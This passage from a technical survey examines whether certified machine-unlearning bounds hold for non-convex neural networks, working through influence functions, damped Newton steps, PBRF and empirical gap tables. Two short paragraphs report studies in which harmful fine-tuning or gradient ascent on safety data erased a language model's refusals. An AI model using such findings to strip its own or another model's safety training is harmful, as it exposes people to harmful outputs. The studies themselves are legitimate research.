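Qiao and colleagues say that their bound applies to non-convex losses because the method never inverts a Hessian. Avoiding the inverse does let a data holder compute the update whatever the signs of the eigenvalues, but any negative eigenvalue makes ρ greater than 1. With η = 0.05 and a smallest eigenvalue of −1, ρ is 1.05, which compounds to about 10²¹ after 1,000 steps.

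A largest eigenvalue above 2/η, which is 40 here, also makes ρ greater than 1, and networks trained at the edge of stability have a largest eigenvalue close to that limit. A direction with zero curvature gives a factor of exactly 1, so ρ is at least 1 for any network with such a direction.

Shrinking the step size limits the damage from negative curvature because the step sizes then have a finite sum. With q = 0.995 they add up to 10, and the growth caused by an eigenvalue of −1 stays below 20,000 instead of reaching 10²¹. With q = 0.99 it stays below about 140. But faster decay also leaves training further from the minimum. In a direction with curvature 0.1, training covers about 63 per cent of the distance to the minimum with q = 0.995 and only 39 per cent with q = 0.99.

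Reducing the step size η cannot bring the factor that multiplies old errors below 1 in a direction of negative curvature, so errors there never shrink. It may also fail to keep the Hessian's largest eigenvalue below 2/η, since Cohen and colleagues saw that eigenvalue rise to the new limit after they cut the step size. A strong enough penalty on the weights would make every eigenvalue positive, but it changes the model. Qiao and colleagues write that they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all the conditions of their theorem.

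The bound assumes that the error always points in the worst direction. In practice it may not, so the method could work much better than the theorem suggests.

### Measured errors

In the main experiments, Qiao and colleagues trained the two MNIST models with a step size of 0.05 and removed up to 30 per cent of the data. For logistic regression with a strong penalty, the gap at 30 per cent was 0.2097 with the stored vectors and about 0.2466 with either the Newton or the influence step. The Newton and influence gaps agreed to five decimal places, which is odd because removing 30 per cent at random should make the Newton step about 43 per cent longer than the influence step.

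For the CNN, the stored vectors left a gap of 0.90. The predicted and actual changes in forget-set loss had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 and a Pearson correlation of 0.74. The Newton and influence steps, with damping of 0.01, were accurate for some forget sets and far off for others. The table shows the gaps after removing 20 per cent, including those for two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

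| Model and data | Newton step | Influence step | Stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CNN, MNIST | 1.78 | 3.12 | 0.68 |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 2.41 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The influence step beat the Newton step on both Fashion-MNIST networks, the opposite of their ranking in the convex theory. If the Hessian has eigenvalues below −0.01, damping of 0.01 leaves them negative, and neither step is guaranteed to move towards a minimum.

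After noise was added, the MNIST CNN had 91.5 per cent accuracy with the stored vectors, compared with 83.5 per cent for the Newton step and 93.75 per cent for retraining. But its certificate used ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, which offers no meaningful protection because e¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³. By the paper's formula, a gap of 0.68 requires noise of about 0.015 per weight at ε = 100 and 1.5 at ε = 1. The formula is valid only for ε up to 1. At ε = 100 it gives too little noise, so the true ε would be about 1,000.

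The formula also requires an upper bound on the gap. The theorem gives no useful bound for a CNN, and measuring the gap requires a retrained model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of unlearning verification, classifies the method as certified, but that label has little support for neural networks.

The results also depend heavily on the step size. These are the gaps after removing 30 per cent, from a single random seed:

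| Step size | Logistic regression | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.128 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 0.178 | 0.372 |
| 0.05 | 0.210 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 2.72 |
| 0.3 | 40.64 | 2,455 |

A factor above 1 would produce a jump like the one at 0.3. The gaps at the top are small partly because smaller steps over the same number of epochs leave less training to undo.

On ResNet-18, removing 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images left a gap of 0.06, with accuracy within 0.01 percentage points of retraining. Qiao and colleagues do not report the gap for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed. On a face dataset of 984 images, where training was unstable, accuracy was 71.9 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for retraining.

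### Replaying the path after a request

*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) had already used the training path differently, by rerunning training on the retained set while skipping most of the gradient computations. It stores the weights wₜ and the gradient at every step of the original training. At the rerun's weights vₜ, it estimates the full-data gradient as the stored gradient plus an approximate Hessian times (vₜ − wₜ). L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, builds the approximation from recent changes in weights and gradients.

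They then compute the forgotten examples' gradients exactly at vₜ and subtract them. The forgotten examples' curvature therefore drops out, which avoids the error that the stored vectors share with the influence step. Exact gradients for the first few steps, and at regular intervals afterwards, keep the approximation accurate.

For strongly convex losses and full-batch training, Wu and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks faster than m/n, the usual order of the change caused by deletion. For SGD with batch size b, the bound gains a term of order b^(−¼) that does not depend on the number of deleted examples. This term is about 0.1 before constants for their batches of 10,200, but the measured gaps for logistic regression were below 0.0001 after deleting up to 1 per cent of the data.

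Replaying was 1.6 to 6.5 times faster than retraining for logistic regression, but only about 1.4 times faster for a two-layer network. The theory does not cover that network, so the algorithm computes exact gradients at least every second step and wherever the loss is not locally convex.

### Later work on the whole path

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends products of Hessian terms to continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. The retrained model skips the deleted tasks. The paper's bound uses damped Hessians and a Hessian-Lipschitz constant.

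*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) goes beyond the linear approximation. It treats a model's output as a function of n numbers, one per training example, where 0 keeps the example and 1 removes it. The recursion above gives the first-order term of this function's Taylor series. Higher-order terms capture how deletions interact, but storing even the second-order terms would take n² numbers. Gunn instead repeats training with the n numbers moving in random directions and records several orders of derivatives along each direction.

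The method assumes what Gunn calls stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. They did for microgpt, a tiny language model trained on names. In one test, Gunn removed the 18 names containing the letter x and predicted the loss on the name "max". The first-order estimate was inaccurate, and adding higher-order terms corrected it. Adding up stored vectors would be inaccurate in the same way for a group of related examples like these names.

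With Gunn's constants, the guarantee would require roughly 80,000 training runs for an error parameter of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, but the experiment used 500. Gunn also predicts individual outputs rather than the retrained weights, so the result does not bound the gap between edited and retrained parameters or certify an edited model.

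## Where the bounds break when the loss is not convex

The Newton and influence bounds assume that the retained-set loss has one minimum, that its Hessian has only positive eigenvalues and changes slowly, and that training has converged. Regularised logistic regression can satisfy all of these conditions, but a neural network can violate every one. Most of the resulting problems can be seen in a loss with a single weight.

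### A loss with two wells

Let the retained-set loss be

L(w) = ¼(w² − 1)² + sw

When s = 0, the curve has equally deep wells at w = −1 and w = 1, with a hump between them. Suppose the full training set corresponds to s = 0, training ended at w = 1, and deleting the forget set raises s. The loss on the forgotten examples is then −sw, which has no curvature, so the Newton and influence steps are identical.

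The slope at any weight w is w³ − w + s and the curvature is 3w² − 1. At w = 1 the slope is s and the curvature is 2, so the step ends at 1 − s/2.

If s = 0.2, the step ends at 0.90. The right-hand well has moved to 0.879, so the step misses it by only 0.021. But the left-hand well, now at −1.088, has become the deeper one, and retraining from another starting point can end there, which makes the parameter gap 1.988.

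If s = 0.5, the step ends at 0.75. The right-hand well disappears once s exceeds 0.385, so the only minimum is at −1.19. Retraining ends there from any starting point, which leaves a gap of 1.94.

| | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at the starting weight | 2 | 2 |
| End of the Newton step | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Minimum on the right | 0.879 | none |
| Minimum on the left | −1.088 | −1.19 |
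| Newton bound with μ = 2 and M = 6 | 0.015 | 0.094 |
| True parameter gap | 0.021 or 1.988 | 1.94 |

The Hessian at the starting weight is 2 in both cases, so its value there does not reveal that the bound will fail. A data holder who took μ = 2 from that Hessian and M = 6 from its rate of change there would calculate a bound below the true gap each time. At s = 0.2 the bound fails even for the nearby minimum, because the curvature drops from 2 to 1.3 between the starting weight and that minimum.

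The local test of Rubinstein and Hopkins does better because it needs a lower limit on curvature only around the point where the step ends. At s = 0.2, the gradient residual is 0.029 and the curvature stays above 0.92 within 0.1 of that point, so a minimum must lie within 0.032 of it. At s = 0.5, the residual is 0.172 and no neighbourhood meets the test's condition, so the test correctly gives no guarantee. The test also cannot determine which well retraining would end in.

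### More than one minimum

A network with more weights than examples often has a flat valley of minima instead of separate wells. A model with two weights might, for instance, have loss ½(w₁ − 1)² on example A and ½(w₂ − 1)² on example B. Training on both from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while retraining without B from the same start ends at (1, 0).

But (1, 1) also minimises A's loss, so further training on A alone does not change the weights. B's gradient at (1, 1) is zero because the model fits B perfectly, so an influence step does not change them either, and everything the model learned from B stays in w₂.

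Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe the same obstacle in deep networks. Once a model has fitted the forget set, gradient descent on the retained set hardly changes its predictions for the forgotten examples. In their linear regression with 400 weights, 100 examples and 5 deletions, less than 0.01 per cent of the change that retraining made to the weights lay in the span of the retained inputs. The change therefore lay almost entirely in directions where only the penalty supplies curvature and the Hessian's eigenvalues are smallest.

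A data holder can detect multiple minima by training more than once. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compare retraining from the original starting weights with continuing from the trained weights, and call the difference the warm-start gap. The gap is zero for a strongly convex loss. Random choices of starting weights and batch order can also produce different models from the same data, so Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, try to predict how a change in the data shifts the distribution of outputs across training runs.

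### Zero and negative eigenvalues

In the two-weight example, the Hessian of A's loss has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so it has no inverse and the Newton step is undefined. The Hessian spectra of trained networks suggest the same problem, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical influence formula is undefined when the Hessian has no inverse.

Negative eigenvalues are harder to notice because the inverse can still exist. In the double well with s = 0.5, the first Newton step goes from 1 to 0.75 and the second goes to 0.5. At 0.5, the loss falls towards the left, but the curvature is −0.25. Dividing the slope by this negative curvature sends the third step uphill, back to 1. Further Newton steps repeat this cycle and never reach the minimum at −1.19.

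Lanczos iteration can reveal clearly negative Hessian eigenvalues before an update. Divergence in LiSSA is a cruder sign of them, since each iteration enlarges the error in any direction of negative curvature. The usual remedy is damping, which makes the Hessian invertible but changes the problem that the step solves.

### Curvature that changes during the step

At s = 0.5, the curvature falls from 2 at the starting weight to zero at w = 0.577, but the Newton step treats it as 2 throughout. A data holder with the retained set can see the effect of this mismatch by recomputing the gradient after the step. The remaining gradient would be zero if the loss were quadratic, but here it is 34 per cent of the initial gradient, compared with 14 per cent at s = 0.2.

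For many networks, the constant M does not exist. ReLU, a common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. When a change in the weights switches a ReLU unit on or off for some example, the slope of the loss can jump, so the Hessian's rate of change has no finite limit across that point.

### Training that stops early

Both updates rely on the gradients of all n examples summing to zero at the trained weights. If training stops early, they sum to a nonzero vector h instead. If g is the summed gradient of the forgotten examples, the retained-set gradient is then h − g rather than −g. The influence formula leaves out h. A data holder can include it by computing the retained-set gradient directly, but the update then also continues training, and most of the change in the weights may be unrelated to the deletion.

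If retraining would also stop early, the retrained weights are not at a minimum. A small gradient residual then shows that the unlearned model is near a minimum (if the curvature there is positive), but not that it is near the retrained model.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence estimates on a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. For each of two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and trained for two more epochs without it. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was below 0.15 for both test images. When they trained for two more epochs with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing a single training image could hardly change the loss enough to be distinguishable from a drop of that size.

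### Same outputs, different weights

When the loss has many minima, distance in weights is a poor guide to how the model behaves. For example, a network might have two ReLU units, one with input weight 1 and output weight 3, and the other with input weight −1 and output weight 1. Swapping them, as in the reordering mentioned earlier, moves the weights by a distance of 4 but leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer with 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings.

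The swap also shows that the loss is not convex. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives both units an input weight of zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If the loss were convex, the average of two networks with equal loss could not have a higher loss than either.

Retraining with a new random seed can move the weights a long way for similar reasons.

A model can also behave very differently after a small change in its weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama2-7b on harmless examples and separately on harmful ones. Each version ended at a distance of 0.13 from the original weights. The share of harmful requests that the model answered changed by 0.24 percentage points after harmless fine-tuning and by 90.71 points after harmful fine-tuning. Neither version is an unlearned model, but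 the experiment shows how much the effect of a weight change of a given size can depend on its direction.

### Comparing outputs across many models

Georgiev and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing the outputs of many models, since one retrained model is only one random draw. They train 100 models without the forget set, then train another 100 on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each. For every image, they record each model's margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct class. Their metric, KLoM, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' histograms of margins, which is zero when the histograms match.

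Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM separately for forgotten, retained and unseen images. They report the 95th percentile as well as the average, because a good average alone could hide a group of badly unlearned images. Reordering a network's units has no effect on the score, and variation between random seeds appears in both histograms. KLoM also penalises a model that guesses at random, which would pass a membership test that only checks whether the model's outputs on forgotten and unseen images are similar.

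The comparison needs 100 retrained models for each forget set, and it still cannot replace a certificate. A sample of 100 models will usually miss an event that has probability 10⁻⁴, and checking one image at a time can miss patterns spread across many images. Someone with access to the weights might also find traces that the margins do not show.

In tests on two image datasets with ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 models, earlier methods often scored worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. Many of them use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, even though the loss after retraining is unknown. Some forgotten images reach that loss early and then overshoot it while others are still below it. For images that closely resemble retained ones, retraining might not raise the loss at all.

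When Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned the original model to reproduce a retrained model's outputs, they closely matched retraining with less than 5 per cent of its computation. Retraining took over 60 per cent of a full run to do as well on the forget set. So for these forget sets, some model with weights close to the original's behaves like a retrained one, even if retraining ends up somewhere else, and minimising the distance to one retrained model would be the wrong aim here.

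In practice the retrained model's outputs are unavailable, so Datamodel Matching, which has no error bound, predicts them. It trains between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula for how each training example affects an output. The data holder does this only once, and the method's computation figures exclude it. Replacing the formula with an estimate based on influence functions cut the computation for this preparation by a factor of 1,000. The results were worse but still better than those of earlier methods.

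### Are influence functions fragile?

Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on networks of increasing size. They started with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation was 0.508 after they added damping of 0.001. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

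The pattern on larger networks was less regular. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights but only 0.24 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 with weight decay, and three of the five networks had higher correlations without it.

These figures may overstate the accuracy of influence functions. Basu and colleagues measured the true effect of removing an image by continuing training from the trained weights, which excludes the warm-start gap. However, they report that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations in one check. For the larger networks, they also tested only the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. In the network with 2,600 weights, correlations were much lower for less influential images. Deletion requests can concern any example, so results for highly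 influential images are weak evidence of accuracy on a typical request.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and found no significant effect of width or depth. The largest eigenvalue grew with both, so greater curvature alone did not make the estimates worse. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition. But on Iris they retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its weights. With the other layers fixed, the usual classification loss is a convex function of those weights, so the experiment barely tests the effect of non-convexity.

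Epifano and colleagues' criticism of the evaluation methods is stronger. They show two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, one in which the estimated and true effects agree apart from scale and another in which they differ greatly. They also found that the test loss during retraining settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggests that the network left its original minimum. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a significant correlation only for the smallest network. They conclude that flawed tests cannot establish that influence functions are inaccurate. That is fair, but a lack of evidence against the estimate does not give a data holder the bound they need.

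### A different quantity from retraining

Bae and colleagues explain the low correlations by arguing that influence functions on neural networks accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They divide the difference between the influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained weights. The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like a penalty on moving away from those weights. The non-convergence gap is the effect of further training, which retraining includes but influence functions do not. The last two parts are the Taylor expansion error and the solver error. The table gives the average distance between network outputs that each part causes when one example is deleted.

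| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Taylor error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

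The Taylor error is small partly because damping keeps the weights close to their starting values, and partly because each test deleted only one example. Bae and colleagues found that the error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. Rapidly changing curvature may therefore be a problem when unlearning a large forget set, even where the error from deleting one example is small.

Removing the first three parts leaves what they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Despite the name, it is a set of weights, namely those that minimise

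average of D(new outputs, old outputs) − (1/n) · (loss on the forgotten example) + (τ/2) · (squared distance from the trained weights)

D is the Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the outputs, and the average is over all n training examples. The PBRF therefore raises the loss on the forgotten example while keeping the predictions and weights close to those of the original model. The original model minimises this objective when nothing is deleted, even if its training never converged.

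For each of five networks on MNIST, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate. The table shows the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
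| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation below about 0.44 in absolute value could easily be chance, so most of the correlations with retraining are compatible with no relationship. The agreement with the PBRF is clear in every network.

Another experiment supports their account of non-convergence. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the deleted example. Taking the difference between the two results cancels much of the effect of the extra training. Across four datasets, this raised the correlation with influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92.

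Influence functions can therefore be useful for questions that do not depend on retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST images, then found over 80 per cent of the errors by checking the fifth of the images with the highest influence scores.

For unlearning, however, the PBRF is the wrong standard. Its objective pulls the weights towards a model trained on the forgotten data, and it also preserves the predictions for the forgotten example. In the earlier example with losses ½(w₁ − 1)² and ½(w₂ − 1)², deleting B leaves the PBRF at (1, 1), while retraining gives (1, 0). An influence step here reproduces the PBRF exactly, so it removes nothing. To support a certificate, a proof that an edit is close to the PBRF would also need a bound on the distance from the PBRF to the retrained model. The first three parts of the disagreement make up that distance.

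### Evidence from language models

Researchers working on large language models have largely accepted this change of target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF because the weights' response to a deletion is not uniquely defined when the Hessian is singular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance.

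Researchers have also tried to answer the original question without assuming convexity. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that deep learning has no efficient closed formula for influence, and instead computes it exactly by differentiating through the training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show, without restrictive convexity assumptions, that influence functions are a limit of this kind of differentiation. Both results concern the derivative with respect to an example's weight in training, and neither bounds the error of extrapolating from that derivative to a complete deletion.

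Li and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the training examples responsible for a language model's behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then looked for the source of its harmful answers. Three influence methods identified harmful examples with an accuracy of 0.1 to 7.3 per cent, while comparing the model's internal representations of the examples reached 97.7 per cent. Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones and did not measure agreement with retraining, so their results are better evidence of the methods' usefulness than of their error in estimating the effect of a deletion.

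Li and colleagues saw signs of two of the failures described above. The weights kept changing after the loss had settled, so it was unclear when training had converged. LiSSA also performed almost the same as a method that ignores the Hessian. They attribute this similarity to damping, and argue that when the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. But their estimate of the error is small only if the largest eigenvalue is much smaller than the damping, and a low-rank matrix can have very large eigenvalues.

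Yu and colleagues' experiments on the order of training show that unlearning can give very different results from equally legitimate starting points. They moved only the safety training, which taught models to refuse harmful requests, between four positions in a sequence of fine-tuning stages. Removing that stage leaves the same sequence in every case, so all four models have the same retraining target, though Yu and colleagues did not measure how close any of them came to it. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, an epoch of gradient ascent on the safety data lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 2.704 when that data had come third, but raised it by 0.855 when it had come last. The order also affected whether the lost probability shifted to paraphrases of the forgotten answer or to different content.

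## Repairs for neural networks and what their bounds are worth

Researchers have tried to make the Newton step work for neural networks by changing how the network trains, how the update works, or both, so that the constants a bound needs exist. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) change both in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. Their theorem covers non-convex losses and leads to a formal certificate, but a data holder still has to check whether the bound is smaller than the guarantee for leaving the model unchanged.

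### A ball and a damped step

During training, Zhang and colleagues keep the weights in a ball of radius C around zero. If a training step would take the weights outside the ball, they move the weights to the nearest point in the ball. Retraining follows the same rule, so the trained weights w and the retrained weights r both lie in the ball.

When a deletion request arrives, the data holder computes the gradient g and the Hessian H of the retained set's average loss at w. Because H may have zero or negative eigenvalues, the data holder adds damping τ and moves to

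u = w − (H + τI)⁻¹g

The last step is to add Gaussian noise in proportion to the bound on ‖u − r‖.

Zhang and colleagues require τ to exceed the spectral norm of H. No eigenvalue of H is less than minus its spectral norm, and damping adds τ to each eigenvalue, so all the eigenvalues of H + τI are positive. A τ larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue would be enough, but the spectral norm is easier to estimate. The bound does not otherwise depend on the spectral norm.

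This threshold makes the step short. On a quadratic loss, a damped step covers a fraction a/(a + τ) of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature a. If τ exceeds the largest curvature, the step covers less than half the distance in every direction. In the two-weight bowl with curvatures 10 and 1, a step with τ = 11 covers 48 per cent of the distance along the steep axis and 8 per cent along the flat one.

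Let D be the distance from w to r, and assume that the retained-set gradient is zero at r. Repeating the derivation of the Newton bound for the damped step gives

‖u − r‖ ≤ D(MD/2 + τ) / (τ + λ_min)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The extra τ in the numerator is there because a damped step solves a different problem from retraining. Two points in the ball are at most 2C apart, so D ≤ 2C and

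‖u − r‖ ≤ 2C(MC + τ) / (τ + λ_min)

Inverting H + τI is impractical for a large network, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the inverse with LiSSA and add a term for the error of the estimate. They later corrected this term because they had misread the notation in the paper it came from. The corrected term is larger by a factor of τ + β, which changes how the bound behaves, though they write that it doesn't affect their conclusions. The main part of the original term shrank towards zero as τ grew, but the corrected one doesn't, and with β = 1 it is always more than 16 times 2C.

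### Comparing the bound with doing nothing

Releasing w unchanged already guarantees a parameter gap of at most 2C, because both models lie in the ball. Even with an exact inverse, the bound for the damped step is below 2C only if MC < λ_min. If H has a negative eigenvalue, as it usually does for the neural networks that the theorem is meant for, this condition cannot hold, and the bound is no better than the guarantee for leaving w unchanged.

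Zhang and colleagues suggest that a limit on the distance between w and r would tighten the bound. It would, but the bound in terms of D is still at least D whenever λ_min is zero or negative, so even a data holder who knew D exactly could not use it to prove that the step helped.

They also recommend raising the damping τ to reduce the bound. This works only when MC is greater than λ_min, which is exactly when the bound is above 2C. As τ grows, the bound then falls towards 2C and the step shrinks towards zero. When MC is less than λ_min and the bound is useful, raising τ increases it.

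The two-well loss from the previous section shows this. With s = 0.5, training ended at w = 1 and the only minimum of the retained-set loss is at w = −1.19. Suppose the weight must stay between −2 and 2, so that C = 2 and M = 12. The smallest eigenvalue at w = 1 is 2, which is positive but far below MC = 24.

| Damping τ | End of the step | True gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.900 | 2.09 | 21.6 |
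| 30 | 0.984 | 2.18 | 6.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 2.19 | 4.09 |
| No update | 1 | 2.19 | 4 |

More damping improves the bound and makes the true gap slightly larger.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements follow the same pattern. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with C = 20, so the guarantee for leaving the model unchanged is 40.

| Damping τ | Bound | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.515 |
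| 10 | 390 | 26.184 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.172 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.169 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.169 |

Every bound in the table is above 40. The measured gap hardly changes, and at τ = 10,000 the step is so short that the gap of 26.169 must be close to the distance between the original and retrained models. The gap was slightly larger with less damping, so the table contains no evidence that the update brought the network closer to the retrained one.

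The size of the gap suggests that retraining ended in a different part of the ball, too far from w for a short step to reach. Two unrelated vectors of length 20 in a high-dimensional space are about 28 apart, so the two trained networks had little more in common than unrelated vectors would.

The published table also seems to predate the correction. With the constants that Zhang and colleagues list (β = M = 1 and λ_min = 0), the corrected bound is above 640 at any damping.

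The proof also assumes that the retained-set gradient is zero at r, which is guaranteed only if r lies inside the ball, because at the boundary the loss may still decrease outwards. When Zhang and colleagues trained without the ball, the unlearned and retrained networks were about 47 apart. This is more than the ball's diameter, so at least one network lay outside it, and the constraint probably affected training when it was applied. A second version of their bound, meant for training that stops early, allows a non-zero gradient at r, but the data holder must then bound a gradient at unknown weights.

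### The certificate and the forgetting tests

The theorem needs values for β, M and λ_min, but finding valid ones for a neural network is intractable. Zhang and colleagues set β and M to 1 and λ_min to 0 by hand, and acknowledge that this makes the stated certification level imprecise. Setting λ_min to 0 also assumes there is no negative curvature, which the method is supposed to handle.

The damping did not always meet the paper's own threshold. For the MNIST network, the paper reports a spectral norm of about 12.1 on random batches but uses τ = 1. It argues that less damping only gives a larger, still valid bound. That is true if no eigenvalue of H is below −1, but if one is, H + τI has a negative eigenvalue and the derivation fails.

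They chose the noise first, to preserve accuracy, and then calculated the ε it supports. They report ε from 100 to 5,000, with δ of at least 0.1. For the CIFAR-10 network, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight. By their noise formula, using that much noise to hide a gap of 40 gives an ε of about 90,000 at δ = 0.1. Reaching ε = 1 would require a standard deviation of about 90 on every weight, in a network whose weight vector has a norm of at most 20.

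The edited models may still have forgotten some of what they were meant to forget. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,000 random training images from each of three networks and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the removed images.

| Forget-set F1 | Original | After the damped step and noise | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.30 | 97.60 | 97.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.97 | 87.83 | 82.67 |
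| SVHN | 94.53 | 93.73 | 93.13 |

On MNIST and SVHN, the score moved more than halfway to the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, where retraining made the largest difference, it moved 3 per cent of the way. These are averages over three random seeds, and the standard deviations on MNIST and SVHN are about as large as the changes.

The method does better on other tests. Relearning time is the number of epochs of training on the forget set needed for the loss on that set to fall to a chosen threshold, and a longer time suggests that less information remained. On CIFAR-10, the certified model took 25 epochs, the retrained model 17 and the other unlearning methods 14 to 17. On MNIST, the certified model took 24, the retrained model 25 and the other methods 17 to 21. A membership inference attack was also less accurate against the certified model than against the other methods on all three datasets.

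If the aim is to match retraining, 25 epochs is too many compared with 17, although the error is in the safer direction. The choice of threshold also matters. Zhang and colleagues lowered theirs until the methods could be told apart, because most models relearned within one epoch at the first threshold they chose.

They defend the method on the grounds that it ran over ten times faster than retraining, kept accuracy on other images almost unchanged, and did better than most uncertified methods despite a loose certificate. They also point out that earlier convex theorems, such as Sekhari and colleagues', need bounded weights too. They acknowledge that ε cannot be small without ruining the model, and they call for tighter bounds. The empirical argument is reasonable for small image networks of 2024. But the results support the damped step with a little noise as a heuristic, and the certificate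 adds almost nothing to this evidence.

Zhang and colleagues present it as an advantage that the bound stays the same as deletions accumulate. In one test they removed 10,000 images in ten rounds, and the number removed did not increase the bound. The bound already allows the retrained model to be anywhere in the ball, whether one example is deleted or nearly all of them.

### Damping that adapts to the step

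A fixed τ is hard to choose, because too little gives a huge step and too much gives almost none. Bui and colleagues let the length of the step determine the damping. They add M‖d‖³/6 to the second-order Taylor expansion, where d is the step. If M is a valid Hessian-Lipschitz constant, the resulting function is never below the true loss, so a step that minimises it cannot raise the loss. The minimising step satisfies

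d = −(H + τI)⁻¹g, with τ = (M/2)‖d‖

Since τ and d depend on each other, Bui and colleagues solve for τ with a few one-dimensional Newton iterations, starting from a value that makes H + τI positive definite.

In the two-well loss with s = 0.5, the undamped step from 0.5 went uphill because the slope there is 0.125 and the curvature is −0.25. With M = 12, the cubic method sets τ = 1, which raises the curvature to 0.75. The step is then −1/6, which is downhill, towards the minimum at −1.19.

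The method requires only that M exists, so it allows negative eigenvalues. Bui and colleagues state that it converges to the minimiser of the retained-set loss from any starting point, but this can fail when the loss has several minima. With s = 0.2, the method started at 1 converges to the nearby minimum at 0.879 and never reaches the deeper one at −1.088. Bui and colleagues prove no bound on the parameter gap and leave certification to future work.

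Their experiments do show how much the choice of damping matters. They removed 80 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST training images from a network with 20,728 weights. The average length of the update was 3,709 with a pseudoinverse (which inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues), 839 with fixed damping of 0.001, and 0.36 with the cubic method. Test accuracy fell to about 9 per cent with either the pseudoinverse or fixed damping. It was 85.2 per cent with the cubic method and 84.9 per cent with retraining.

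The exact cubic method took 6,355 seconds, about 100 times as long as retraining. A version that uses random batches and Hessian-vector products took 36 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining, and gave nearly the same accuracy.

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* combines fixed damping with a trust region, which limits the length of each step. The method compares the actual fall in loss with the fall predicted by the quadratic approximation. If the ratio of actual to predicted fall is too small, the method rejects the step and shrinks the region. No step may be longer than the gradient's length divided by β, the largest curvature near the current weights.

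Let F be the retained-set loss plus the penalty (τ/2)‖w‖². After T accepted steps from w, the bound is

‖u − r‖ ≤ √(2/μ) · (1 − cμ/β)^(T/2) · √(F(w) − F(r))

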